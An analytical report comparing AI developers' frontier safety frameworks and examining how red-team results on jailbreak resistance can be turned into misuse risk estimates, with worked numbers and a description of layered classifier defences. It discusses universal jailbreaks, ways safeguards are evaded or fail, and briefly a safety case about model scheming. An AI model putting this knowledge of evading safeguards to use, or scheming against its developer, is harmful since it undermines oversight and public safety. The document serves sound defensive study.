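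The rewrite came late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was still working on it. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's blog post *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that rating and said the safeguards must "robustly prevent malicious actors" from using the model for the two things that make it Critical, and must quickly contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. The framework leaves open whether such a description counts as specifying a standard.

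At both levels, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI lists three claims that could support this: users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, monitors catch them before they do too much damage, or only people OpenAI has reason to trust get access. It suggests evidence for each claim, such as the resources red-teamers need for a successful attack, how fast the company repairs a known jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI calls them illustrative and sets no passing score for any of them. Zach Stein-Perlman objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the parts on safeguards mention no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

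OpenAI states more plainly than its competitors who makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides and may accept whatever risk remains. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting the group, which in OpenAI's words does not have the ability to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision afterwards.

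In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The framework has separate risk tiers for cyber offense and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

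### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) has one critical level for each kind of misuse. A model reaches the level for CBRN weapons if, in the company's reference scenarios, it gives attackers with modest resources enough uplift to increase the expected amount of severe harm. Uplift means an improvement over a world without generative AI. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional harm at severe scale. The framework also has an exploratory level for models that could change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations.

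Version 3.1 also added a lower, "tracked" level for CBRN attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". This makes Google DeepMind start assessing and reducing the risk earlier. The company does not say how many deaths or how much damage separates significant harm from severe harm, so outsiders cannot easily tell which level a model has reached.

At either level, the company develops and tests safeguards and assesses the remaining risk before it releases the model. The safeguards may include refusal training, monitoring, account bans, user verification and rewards for finding flaws. For a model at the critical level, the company also writes a safety case. These requirements apply only to external releases. Google DeepMind requires no such safeguards against misuse during development or internal use, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient protection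 against its own staff. OpenAI does require safeguards at that stage for Critical models.

Google DeepMind now recommends "Security Level 2+" for the weights, which is RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The company may release a model without reaching the recommended level if it judges its security adequate on other grounds, for instance because it matches what other companies do for similar models. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, is therefore too generous in saying that the company "commits to a higher security standard".

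Before release, the company must find that the remaining risk is at "an acceptable level". It says it will consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what comparable models offer, and how often people have tried this kind of misuse. If past attempts appear to be few, weaker safeguards may be enough. That is reasonable for fraud or common forms of hacking, where attempts are frequent enough to count. But biological attacks are so rare that the absence of past attempts is little evidence of how dangerous a new model is.

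The framework says safeguards are adequate when the added likelihood of harm "has been reduced to an acceptable level", which is circular because it never defines "acceptable". Google DeepMind admits that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, and it wants safeguards to be proportionate, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function", which it doesn't identify by name, size or place in the company. According to its change log, version 3.1 added a description of its internal governance, but this is a short paragraph in which the company states that it has clearly allocated responsibilities at all levels, without specifying who would have to sign off on a dangerous model.

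### Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026 starts from catastrophic outcomes and describes scenarios that could lead to them. Meta rates a model High if its release "could substantially contribute to any threat scenario". It rates a model Critical if the model's continued development alone could do so, or if its release "could uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the setting it has planned. A model contributes substantially only if it is "a material factor", and uniquely enables a scenario only if it is "an essential controlling factor".

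The scenarios vary in severity. In one, small groups with low or moderate skills carry out complex chemical or biological work. In another, a well-resourced group of experts scales up production of a high-impact agent. The cyber scenarios include a ransom attack on a company with ordinary defenses, the automated discovery of flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find, and fraud on a massive scale.

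Meta uses numerical thresholds for some of its risk ratings. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten tries at each, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated High until Meta has tested it on harder problems. Meta confirms the High rating if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm. Outsiders could check criteria like these far more easily than the wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use.

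Before releasing a High or Critical model, Meta has to define, implement and validate safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". By Meta's definition, a model at that level could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios. On paper this is a demanding standard, since the safeguards have to make a dangerous model about as safe as one that lacks the ability. Meta also matches its tests to the type of release, so if it plans to publish the weights, it considers attackers who can retrain the model.

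The one numerical example for safeguards is much less demanding. On a set of questions about information that could help someone develop biological weapons, Meta would require safe responses to at least 80% of ordinary requests and at least 40% of requests that use typical jailbreaks. Meta presents these figures as an illustration and may raise them, and it also asks for strong additional evidence that the safeguards resist attack. Even so, it is difficult to see how safeguards that fail on 60% of jailbreak requests could make a High model as harmless as a moderate one.

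Meta described its new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous" when announcing it. The thresholds are stricter, because the 2025 test was whether a model would uniquely enable an attack, and most models that help with an attack are not essential to it. But the consequences are looser, with the table entry for Critical models changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Oddly, Meta promises to protect the weights of Critical models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it does not make for the less dangerous High models.

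Two executives run the process. The Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the assessments and reports to the Chief AI Officer. One passage lets either of them approve a release, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The board oversees compliance in general but has no stated role in decisions about particular models.

### xAI

xAI's Risk Management Framework, as METR described it in December 2025, covers malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons, and loss of control. Unlike most other developers, xAI relies mainly on scores in quantitative benchmarks. It describes these as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which commits it to little.

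METR found that xAI's framework covers safeguards for released models, security for the weights, and conditions for halting a release. METR did not list conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests, or a schedule for testing. The main advantage of numerical thresholds is that outsiders can compare a score with a limit. These gaps weaken that advantage, because a reassuring score means little if the company has not promised to test hard or often. On internal authority, METR recorded only that xAI, like the other eleven companies, intends to have some form of oversight.

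### The commitments side by side

| Developer and date | Misuse thresholds | Safeguards they trigger | Standard before release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Two, for chemical and biological weapons | Classifiers, trusted access, security of weights; wider coverage at the higher threshold | "Strong argument" (a recommendation to the industry) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
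| OpenAI, April 2025 | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry and for cyber | Before release at High; during development too at Critical | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Chief executive or delegate; board may reverse |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | One critical level each for CBRN, cyber and manipulation; a lower one for CBRN | Safeguards on external releases; Security Level 2+ recommended at critical levels | Remaining risk "acceptable"; safety case at critical levels | Unnamed "governance function" |
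| Meta, April 2026 | High and Critical, for chemical, biological and cyber scenarios | Before release at High; before further development at Critical | Risk down to "moderate or lower" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| xAI, 2025 | Benchmark scores | Safeguards on released models; security of weights | Conditions for halting a release | Not specified in METR's summary |

### Developers without a published framework

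Several major developers are missing from METR's December 2025 list: France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Some may have published a framework since, but Mistral and DeepSeek probably had not by July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave both an F in that domain.

All five companies have released open-weight models, so their release decisions are the hardest to reverse. With a framework, outsiders would at least know which test results would lead a company to keep its weights private.

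### What the texts leave undefined

None of the four frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta states how likely a catastrophe may be before the company must hold a model back. OpenAI comes closest to giving a number, but only for the size of the harm. Suppose that without safeguards there is a 1 in 100 chance each year of someone using a model to kill thousands of people, and that safeguards lower this to 1 in 1,000. Two reviewers could accept both figures and still disagree about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how low the probability must be.

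A company may also accept more risk from a more useful model. Anthropic has to explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risks, and Meta and Google DeepMind also weigh the two. Most people accept some danger for benefits, as they do with cars. But without a ceiling on risk, a company could justify more of it with each more useful model, and the people who would bear that risk have no part in the decision.

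Anthropic asks for an argument that people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it does not say whether it means a relative or an absolute increase. If the yearly chance of an attack rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, an attack becomes five times as likely, which sounds significant, but the increase is only 0.04 percentage points, which may not sound significant. The choice matters most for very rare and very destructive events. The other companies' terms, "meaningful", "substantially" and "material", are no more precise.

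The companies also measure the increase from different starting points. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its higher threshold, with the best models of 2023. Anthropic names no baseline for its lower threshold. A fixed baseline helps show how much the danger has grown in total, which a company might miss if it compared each model only with the one before and found a small increase every time. Meta is inconsistent. It selects catastrophic outcomes by asking what people could do without general-purpose AI, but it defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing AI models, which measures only the risk a new model adds beyond those models.

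It is also unclear how much power safety staff have when they disagree with company leaders, except at OpenAI, where the chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk works under the Chief AI Officer, who can presumably overrule the director. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, which could give the officer a veto. But the policy has no rule for disagreements between them and does not specify who appoints or can dismiss the officer.

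## How to argue from safeguard tests to a level of risk

Suppose a red team reports that its best tester needed 40 hours to get a dangerous answer out of a protected model. That figure measures effort, but the first condition for a credible plan requires a level of risk. To get from effort to risk, a developer has to estimate how many people would try, how long they would keep trying, and how much the answers would help them. Developers don't explain how to do this in their frameworks. In May 2025, a group that included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute proposed a method.

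### Five steps from a rule to a judgement

The group built on the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a guide from February 2025 that gives developers five steps to follow.

1. State the requirement. The developer writes down what its safeguards must achieve, against which attackers, and under what assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep attackers from reaching the model at all, and some keep the other safeguards working over time. The guide leaves out protection of the model weights.
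3. Gather evidence. This can come from red-teaming, from fixed sets of test questions or from automated attacks. The institute wants third parties either to collect the evidence or to assess what the developer has collected.
4. Plan reassessment. The developer decides how it will keep testing the safeguards after release.
5. Judge sufficiency. The developer writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. The institute would like outsiders to review this document and the public to see at least a redacted version.

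Everything else depends on the first step. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks, for example, tells users what they may not do, and a red team can't test that. The institute would rewrite it as a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. This is better, but every safeguard would fail it, since some attacker with enough skill and time will always get through.

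The requirement becomes testable once it names an actor, a harm and a tolerated risk. For example, people without training in biology who have less than $30,000 to spend must not be able to use the model to add more than 100 expected deaths a year from biological attacks. A developer can then recruit testers at least as capable as those people and find out that its safeguards are inadequate. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* similarly argues that without a threshold for some measure of how well safeguards work, nobody outside the company can see why a test result led to a release.

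### How much risk to tolerate

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating the limit for misuse as expected harm, calculated by multiplying the damage from each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Its yardstick is SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage.

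The law defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but sets no limit on how likely one can be. A developer that tolerates 50 expected deaths a year could be accepting a 1 in 200 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge a similar mismatch in their estimate for cyberattacks, which compares the law's $1 billion threshold for a single incident with a yearly total that comes mostly from small attacks.

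Expected harm is also the same for 100 deaths every year and a 1% yearly chance of 10,000 deaths. Many people would consider the second worse, because a society can cope with steady losses more easily than with a sudden disaster. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. A developer can report both this probability and the expected harm.

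*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a different approach, used in British safety regulation. Under this principle, called ALARP, a company must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Suppose a developer's limit is 100 expected deaths a year and its estimate is 95. If the fixed limit were the only rule, the developer could stop there. Under ALARP, it would still have to make any cheap repair that cut the estimate to 50. But ALARP without a limit would let a company release a very dangerous model if making it safer cost too much, so it seems sensible to use both.

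Developers are reluctant to choose the number themselves. Shah and colleagues wrote that society should decide which harms are severe. Society may be right to have the last word, but developers need a number to test against before society has agreed on one. When six outside reviewers examined one of Google DeepMind's safety cases in 2026, they found no definition of severe harm and had to supply their own. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they settled on losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

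### The claims in the example safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer can no longer argue that the assistant is unable to help with catastrophic misuse. The attackers have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The developer uses refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and account bans, rewards people who report jailbreaks, and repairs its safeguards daily.

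The safety case is a tree of claims, in which the lower ones support those above them. In simplified form:

- **C0.** The assistant does not add risk above a threshold, T, for a given class of harms.
  - **C1.** It could do so only by helping novices along one particular pathway, such as making a certain kind of weapon.
  - **C2.** As long as the developer keeps its safeguards and follows its procedures, help along that pathway adds less risk than T.
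    - **C2.1.** The developer will correct the deployment within one month of noticing that risk is rising towards T.
    - **C2.2.** Its tests give a cautious upper estimate of the risk one month ahead, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working.
    - **C2.3.** That estimate is below T.
  - **C3.** The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the assistant is available.

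C2.2 depends on the most supporting claims. The test requests must resemble those of real attackers, and the safeguards under test must be no stronger than the ones users will face. The testers must be more competent on average than the novices. The model must also behave the same way in tests as in use, which it would not do if it had learned to recognize tests.

The tree makes the weak points in a case easy to see. A reader who is 90% sure of each of the five lowest claims above, and regards them as independent, should be only 59% sure of the conclusion. Clymer and colleagues list only expert judgement as evidence for several claims, including the claim that the test requests are representative.

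### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

Specialists in the threat write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered. Testers then try to get the answers from the protected model, using any wording they like. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives. The result is a curve for each tester that relates hours spent trying to evade the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

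Clymer and colleagues deliberately make the safeguards easier to beat in the test than in real use. Testers may start with the easiest requests, whereas a real misuse project needs answers in a certain order. The developer pays testers for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. Shah and colleagues suggest giving red-teamers similar advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version with looser settings, because a determined attacker may put in much more effort than a tester.

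The developer has to handle account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. It therefore tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. The added time is based on how long a second team takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the range the testers covered.

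To convert the delay into a risk, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. Its main formula is:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

R is the expected damage per year, a is the expected number of attempts per year, and D is the expected damage from a successful attempt. The function f(t) describes how the time invested, t, is distributed across attempters, and p(t) is the chance of success after investing that much time. The integral gives the average chance of success across all attempters, so R is the number of attempts times this average times the damage per success.

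The developer calculates R separately with three success curves: p_none for a world without the assistant, p_pre for the assistant without safeguards, and p_post for the assistant with safeguards. The risk that the protected assistant adds is U = R_post − R_none. The paper's formula for R_none uses p_pre, but this is a misprint, because the paper's own definitions require p_none. Anyone who used the printed formula would subtract the risk of the unprotected assistant and conclude that releasing the protected one saves lives.

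Threat specialists estimate a, D, f(t) and p_none, and they use tests of the model's abilities to estimate p_pre. The red team's results provide the last curve:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has had answered, Q is the number of requests they would make per day to an unprotected model, and E(r) is the total number of days they need to evade the safeguards for r requests. E(r) varies between attackers, so it is a random quantity in the full model. An attacker who would need r/Q days to get r requests answered without safeguards needs r/Q + E(r) days with them.

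### A worked example

The figures in this example are fictional. Of the people who attempt a biological attack, half give up after 30 days, 40% continue for 90 days and 10% for 360 days. With an unprotected model, the chance of success is zero after 10 days, 0.5% after 30, 2% after 90, 2.5% after 120 and 5% after 360.

Attackers make 5 requests a day to the unprotected model, so each request accounts for 0.2 days of work. Safeguards add 0.4 days of evasion per request, which brings each one to 0.6 days, three times as long. An attacker who works for 30 days therefore completes 50 requests and gets as far as they would in 10 days without safeguards. Similarly, 90 days of work with safeguards achieve as much as 30 without them, and 360 as much as 120.

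| Time invested | Share of attempters | Success without AI | Success with unprotected model | Success with protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 90 days | 40% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 360 days | 10% | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Average | | 0.14% | 1.55% | 0.45% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 140 | 1,550 | 450 |

The last row assumes 10 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success. The unprotected model adds 1,410 expected deaths a year to the 140 that would occur anyway, and the protected model adds 310, so the safeguards remove 78% of the added risk. If the developer tolerates at most 100 added expected deaths a year, it still could not release the model under that limit.

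The safeguards completely stop people who give up after a month, but the few who persist for a year are still two and a half times as likely to succeed as they would be without AI. A red team whose members work for a few weeks would learn little directly about those who persist, so the developer would have to extrapolate.

Safeguards that took twice as long to evade, 0.8 days per request, would reduce the added deaths in the model to 95, just inside the tolerance. This assumes that the chance of success rises in a straight line between the given points.

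### When one jailbreak reaches everyone

In the example so far, each attacker has had to defeat the safeguards alone. But one person may find a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every dangerous request in a domain, and post it online. Anyone who sees the post can then evade the safeguards in almost no time, and the added deaths rise back to 1,410 a year.

They do not rise immediately, because attacks take time. Someone who is 60 days into a 90-day attempt when the jailbreak appears has made only as much progress as a user without safeguards makes in 20 days. With 30 unobstructed days left, they finish with the equivalent of 50 days' progress and about a 1% chance of success. That is twice the chance they would have had if the safeguards had kept working, but half the chance they would have had with no safeguards from the start.

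Clymer and colleagues use this lag to justify a rule for repairs. The developer keeps testing its safeguards after release and looks for jailbreaks where attackers would, including on black markets. If the developer predicts from the tests that risk will exceed the threshold, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation in which the safeguards collapse completely on a certain day. With their example settings, the yearly rate of harm takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a repair within one month is fast enough.

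The one-month rule gives a much worse result with the figures above. The improved safeguards add 0.8 days per request and pass on release day, with 95 added deaths. One month after a universal jailbreak appears, people who spend 30 days on an attempt have done all their work unobstructed, and the others have done part of theirs unobstructed. Under the assumptions of Clymer and colleagues' simulation, added deaths would by then be running at a yearly rate of about 640, and the developer would fail claim C2.3. The rule works only if most dangerous attempts last much longer than a month and the developer starts well below its limit.

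The month also begins when the developer notices the problem, which may be some time after the jailbreak appears. Some repairs take longer than a month. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the company can often fix a flaw within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, but that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months to address. In those cases the rule depends on the developer being willing to restrict access during the repair.

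### How much the guesses matter

In the fictional example, whether the developer may release the model depends on the number of attempts. With 3 attempts a year instead of 10, the original safeguards leave 93 added deaths instead of 310, and the developer may release it. The safeguards still reduce deaths by 78%, because changing the number of attempts or the deaths per success changes the totals with and without safeguards by the same proportion. So a developer can know fairly well how much its safeguards help and still have little idea whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

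Additional successful attacks would be too rare for us to correct the guesses from experience in time. In the example, 310 added deaths a year correspond to one additional successful attack about every 32 years. Trials that measure uplift provide more evidence, but the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues were consistent both with models making novices less successful on a typical task and with models making them more than twice as successful.

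The usual substitute is structured questioning of experts, which the nuclear industry also uses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends that specialists study the evidence, discuss it, and give a best guess with a range of uncertainty. Finding enough specialists is difficult. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used human experts to estimate AI's effect for only one of its attack scenarios and had language models simulate the panel for the others. A simulated panel may be convenient for testing the procedure, but it adds no independent knowledge about attackers.

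Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of harm a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then guess how much AI would help different attackers, and calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, access restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access.

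The $67.9 billion figure deserves little confidence, and the calculation leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. But the conclusion that harm from unrestricted access exceeds $1 billion would hold even if the figure were far too high. It holds with the lowest estimate of existing cybercrime, or if defenders cancel out all the added harm from common attacks such as phishing. The conclusion about vetted users is much less certain, because their estimate can fall above or below the limit depending on the starting figure. Rough numbers are therefore most useful when the result is far from the limit. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence "too thin" to propose a numerical limit.

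Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They call their own calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Their main remedy is to make every assumption cautious, so that the true risk is likely to be lower than the estimate. They also recognize a drawback, which is that developers and regulators will start to ignore a method that keeps raising false alarms. Because the factors are multiplied together, a developer that doubles each of five factors for safety gets an estimate 32 times too high.

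Some assumptions also don't seem cautious. The risk model assumes the same number of attempts whether or not the assistant exists. But a capable assistant might lead people to try an attack they would otherwise have considered hopeless. If the protected assistant in the example doubled the number of attempts from 10 to 20, it would add 760 deaths a year rather than 310. Anterola and colleagues' model does allow AI to change the number of attacks.

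The formula also assumes that attackers keep making the same requests however long evasion takes. If each request took 1.6 days of evasion, the formula would give −65 added deaths in the example, because it assumes attackers would keep using a model that is slower than working alone. Real attackers would stop using it. A developer can fix this by never letting p_post fall below p_none, which has no downside and removes an error that favours the developer.

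### Fast harms and multiple routes

The method works best for a project that takes months and needs many answers from the model. It works poorly if an attacker needs only a few answers or can cause the damage within days, as in many cyberattacks. If a hacker uses a jailbroken model to break into a hospital on Tuesday, the hacker needs no more help from it, and repairing the jailbreak on Friday is too late to prevent the attack. Clymer and colleagues leave fast harms for later research.

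Biological attacks may involve a version of the same problem. Anthropic built its 2025 safeguards around people who need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It also considered that someone could get a good plan from the model quickly and carry it out without further help, but said it had no confident view of how likely that was. It left such threats out of its main analysis, though it thought its safeguards would reduce them too. This matters for the calculation because a delay of 0.4 days per answer would slow an attacker who needs 5 answers by only 2 days.

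The second weakness is that C1 allows for only one pathway to serious harm. If there are several, a developer needs test requests for all of them, and attackers will choose whichever the safeguards cover worst. For a stage that an attacker can complete by different routes, Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of success as 1 minus the product of the chances of failure on each route. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a combined chance of 19%, so a developer that tests only one would underestimate the chance of success by almost half.

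Clymer and colleagues reply that the developer can choose a test task on which the safeguards are especially easy to evade, perhaps because it closely resembles legitimate work. If testers can't get help with that task, they probably can't get it with the others. This is reasonable if someone has checked which task is easiest. In a field as varied as hacking, checking may take nearly as much work as testing every task.

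### Objections from safety engineers

The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to aviation, cars and other industries where failures can kill people. In 2026, Feakins and colleagues, who are specialists from that tradition, argued that AI researchers had adopted the term but little of the method. They mainly criticized the 2024 paper *Safety Cases* and the work that followed it.

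Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. A conventional safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no serious enough problems. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not only because test planes did not crash. For a language model, an early decision might be to remove material about weapons from the training data.

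The example safety case avoids part of this objection, since its tests and repairs continue after release. It can also account for earlier decisions, because removing dangerous knowledge during training would lower p_pre and therefore the risk that the safeguards have to address. But Clymer and colleagues start from the finished model. They mention filtering the training data as an alternative but doubt that it would work well, because the same knowledge often has legitimate uses, and they do not require the developer to show that it tried. A safety case that had to show the risk was as low as reasonably practicable would need to include that step.

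A safety case can also become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a formality that approves a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues link this to a criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. The risk seems real for any company that writes its own case, since its staff know which conclusion would let the product ship. The arithmetic does not prevent this, because in the example a developer could turn a failure into a pass by lowering its guess from 10 attempts a year to 3, and no test result would contradict the new guess.

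The defence of a written case is that it at least lets critics see which guess to attack. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case supports this. That case is about scheming rather than misuse. Scheming is when a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The case depends on the premise that a misaligned model would need "top human-level" stealth to cause severe harm. The reviewers challenged that premise with examples of ordinary mistakes that caused large losses or disruption without any concealment. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million. In 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers.

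They also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the document to decide on a release or had written it as a research exercise. They had no access to any hazard analysis behind it and didn't know which parts of Google "internal deployment" covered. Still, they called the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model, and they could find its faults because Google DeepMind had published it.

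### What developers have published on misuse

No developer appears to have published a misuse case that derives a numerical level of risk from red-team effort. The closest is Anthropic's report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, published in the same month as the paper by Clymer and colleagues. It covers all five of the institute's steps: Anthropic interprets its requirement, describes the attackers and the safeguards, presents test results, argues that the safeguards are sufficient, and explains how it will reassess them. The results include the hours testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, the kind of measurement the uplift model requires.

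Anthropic deliberately did not estimate the risk of catastrophe numerically. It wrote that confident numerical statements about this risk were "not currently feasible", and adopted a "largely qualitative" standard. This standard required the company to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help people get weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in those paths. Anthropic argued that its policy did not require protection against every path or complete protection against any.

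A standard of significant obstacles is very easy to meet. Safeguards that triple the time an attack takes and remove 78% of the added risk would surely meet it, yet in the example they leave three times the tolerable number of deaths. Refusing to invent numbers is defensible when the evidence is this poor, since a made-up probability could give the public false confidence. But Anthropic could have avoided false precision by giving a range, or by stating how many attempts a year its safeguards could withstand before the risk became unacceptable.

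Anthropic's later reports assess the remaining risk in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rates the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones as low "but with substantial uncertainty". It considers both Anthropic's marginal risk and the risk if the whole industry behaved as Anthropic does. This is more than most developers provide, but the ratings are as open to interpretation as the wording of the frameworks. It is unclear whether "very low" includes a 3% yearly chance of an additional mass-casualty attack, which is roughly the risk from the protected model in the example.

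An incident at Anthropic also shows why C3, the claim that safeguards stay in place, needs its own evidence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Red-teaming the classifiers could not have revealed this, because it tests how well they work when they are on. To support C3, a developer would need to check regularly that every route to the model passes through the safeguards it has tested.

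## How well safeguards on hosted models resist misuse

The second condition is that safeguards hold against the relevant attackers over time. Much of the public evidence on this comes from Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers. The UK's AI Security Institute and the research nonprofit FAR.AI have also tested several developers' models, with less favorable results.

### How a layered defence handles a request

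In October 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of safeguards: limits on who gets access, classifiers that run while the model answers, slower classifiers that review conversations afterwards, and rapid patching of any jailbreaks discovered. Together with the model's own training, these layers would handle a dangerous request roughly as follows.

1. Trained refusal. The model declines to answer. This covers every kind of harmful request at no extra running cost, but Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that widely known universal jailbreaks could defeat it on most models.
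2. Input classifier. A separate model screens the request. It can stop a request that would have persuaded the main model to cooperate, but it may pass an innocent-looking question that leads to a dangerous answer.
3. Output classifier. Another model checks the answer as it appears and can cut it off in mid-sentence. It catches dangerous content however the user asked for it, except where the answer looks harmless without the question.
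4. Later monitoring. More powerful classifiers go over past conversations. No user is waiting, so they can take more time and computing power. They may reveal a jailbreak that the faster classifiers missed, though too late to take the answer back.
5. Account action. The developer bans the user. The classifiers only block particular exchanges, and without a ban the same person could keep trying until something worked.
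6. Repair. The developer retrains its classifiers on the jailbreaks it has discovered. This also stops attackers it never identified, but only after someone has found the gap and the developer has heard about it.

Anthropic pays a bounty for reported jailbreaks and hires firms to watch black markets so that it hears about gaps in its safeguards. It relies on these sources more than it once planned to. In February 2026, it wrote that it had "de-emphasized" after-the-fact monitoring because the results had not been "actionable enough to prioritize".

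Anthropic still acts against accounts, and reported disrupting malicious operations in seven areas, including biological misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). All but one of the cases involved models less capable than Fable and Mythos. These cases show that some misuse gets past the first layers of safeguards and that Anthropic catches an unknown share of it.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

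Anthropic calls its classifiers "constitutional" because it trains them from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to generate thousands of harmless and harmful examples, and the classifiers learn from these. When a new threat appears, the company can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of them got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let a little more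 text through after the classifier had triggered.

That early version also refused many more harmless requests than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more tolerant version and tested it automatically on a fixed set of jailbreak attempts. It blocked over 95% of them, while the model alone refused 14%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. Hundreds of people had attacked the strict early version rather than this one, so the paper's two main results are for different systems.

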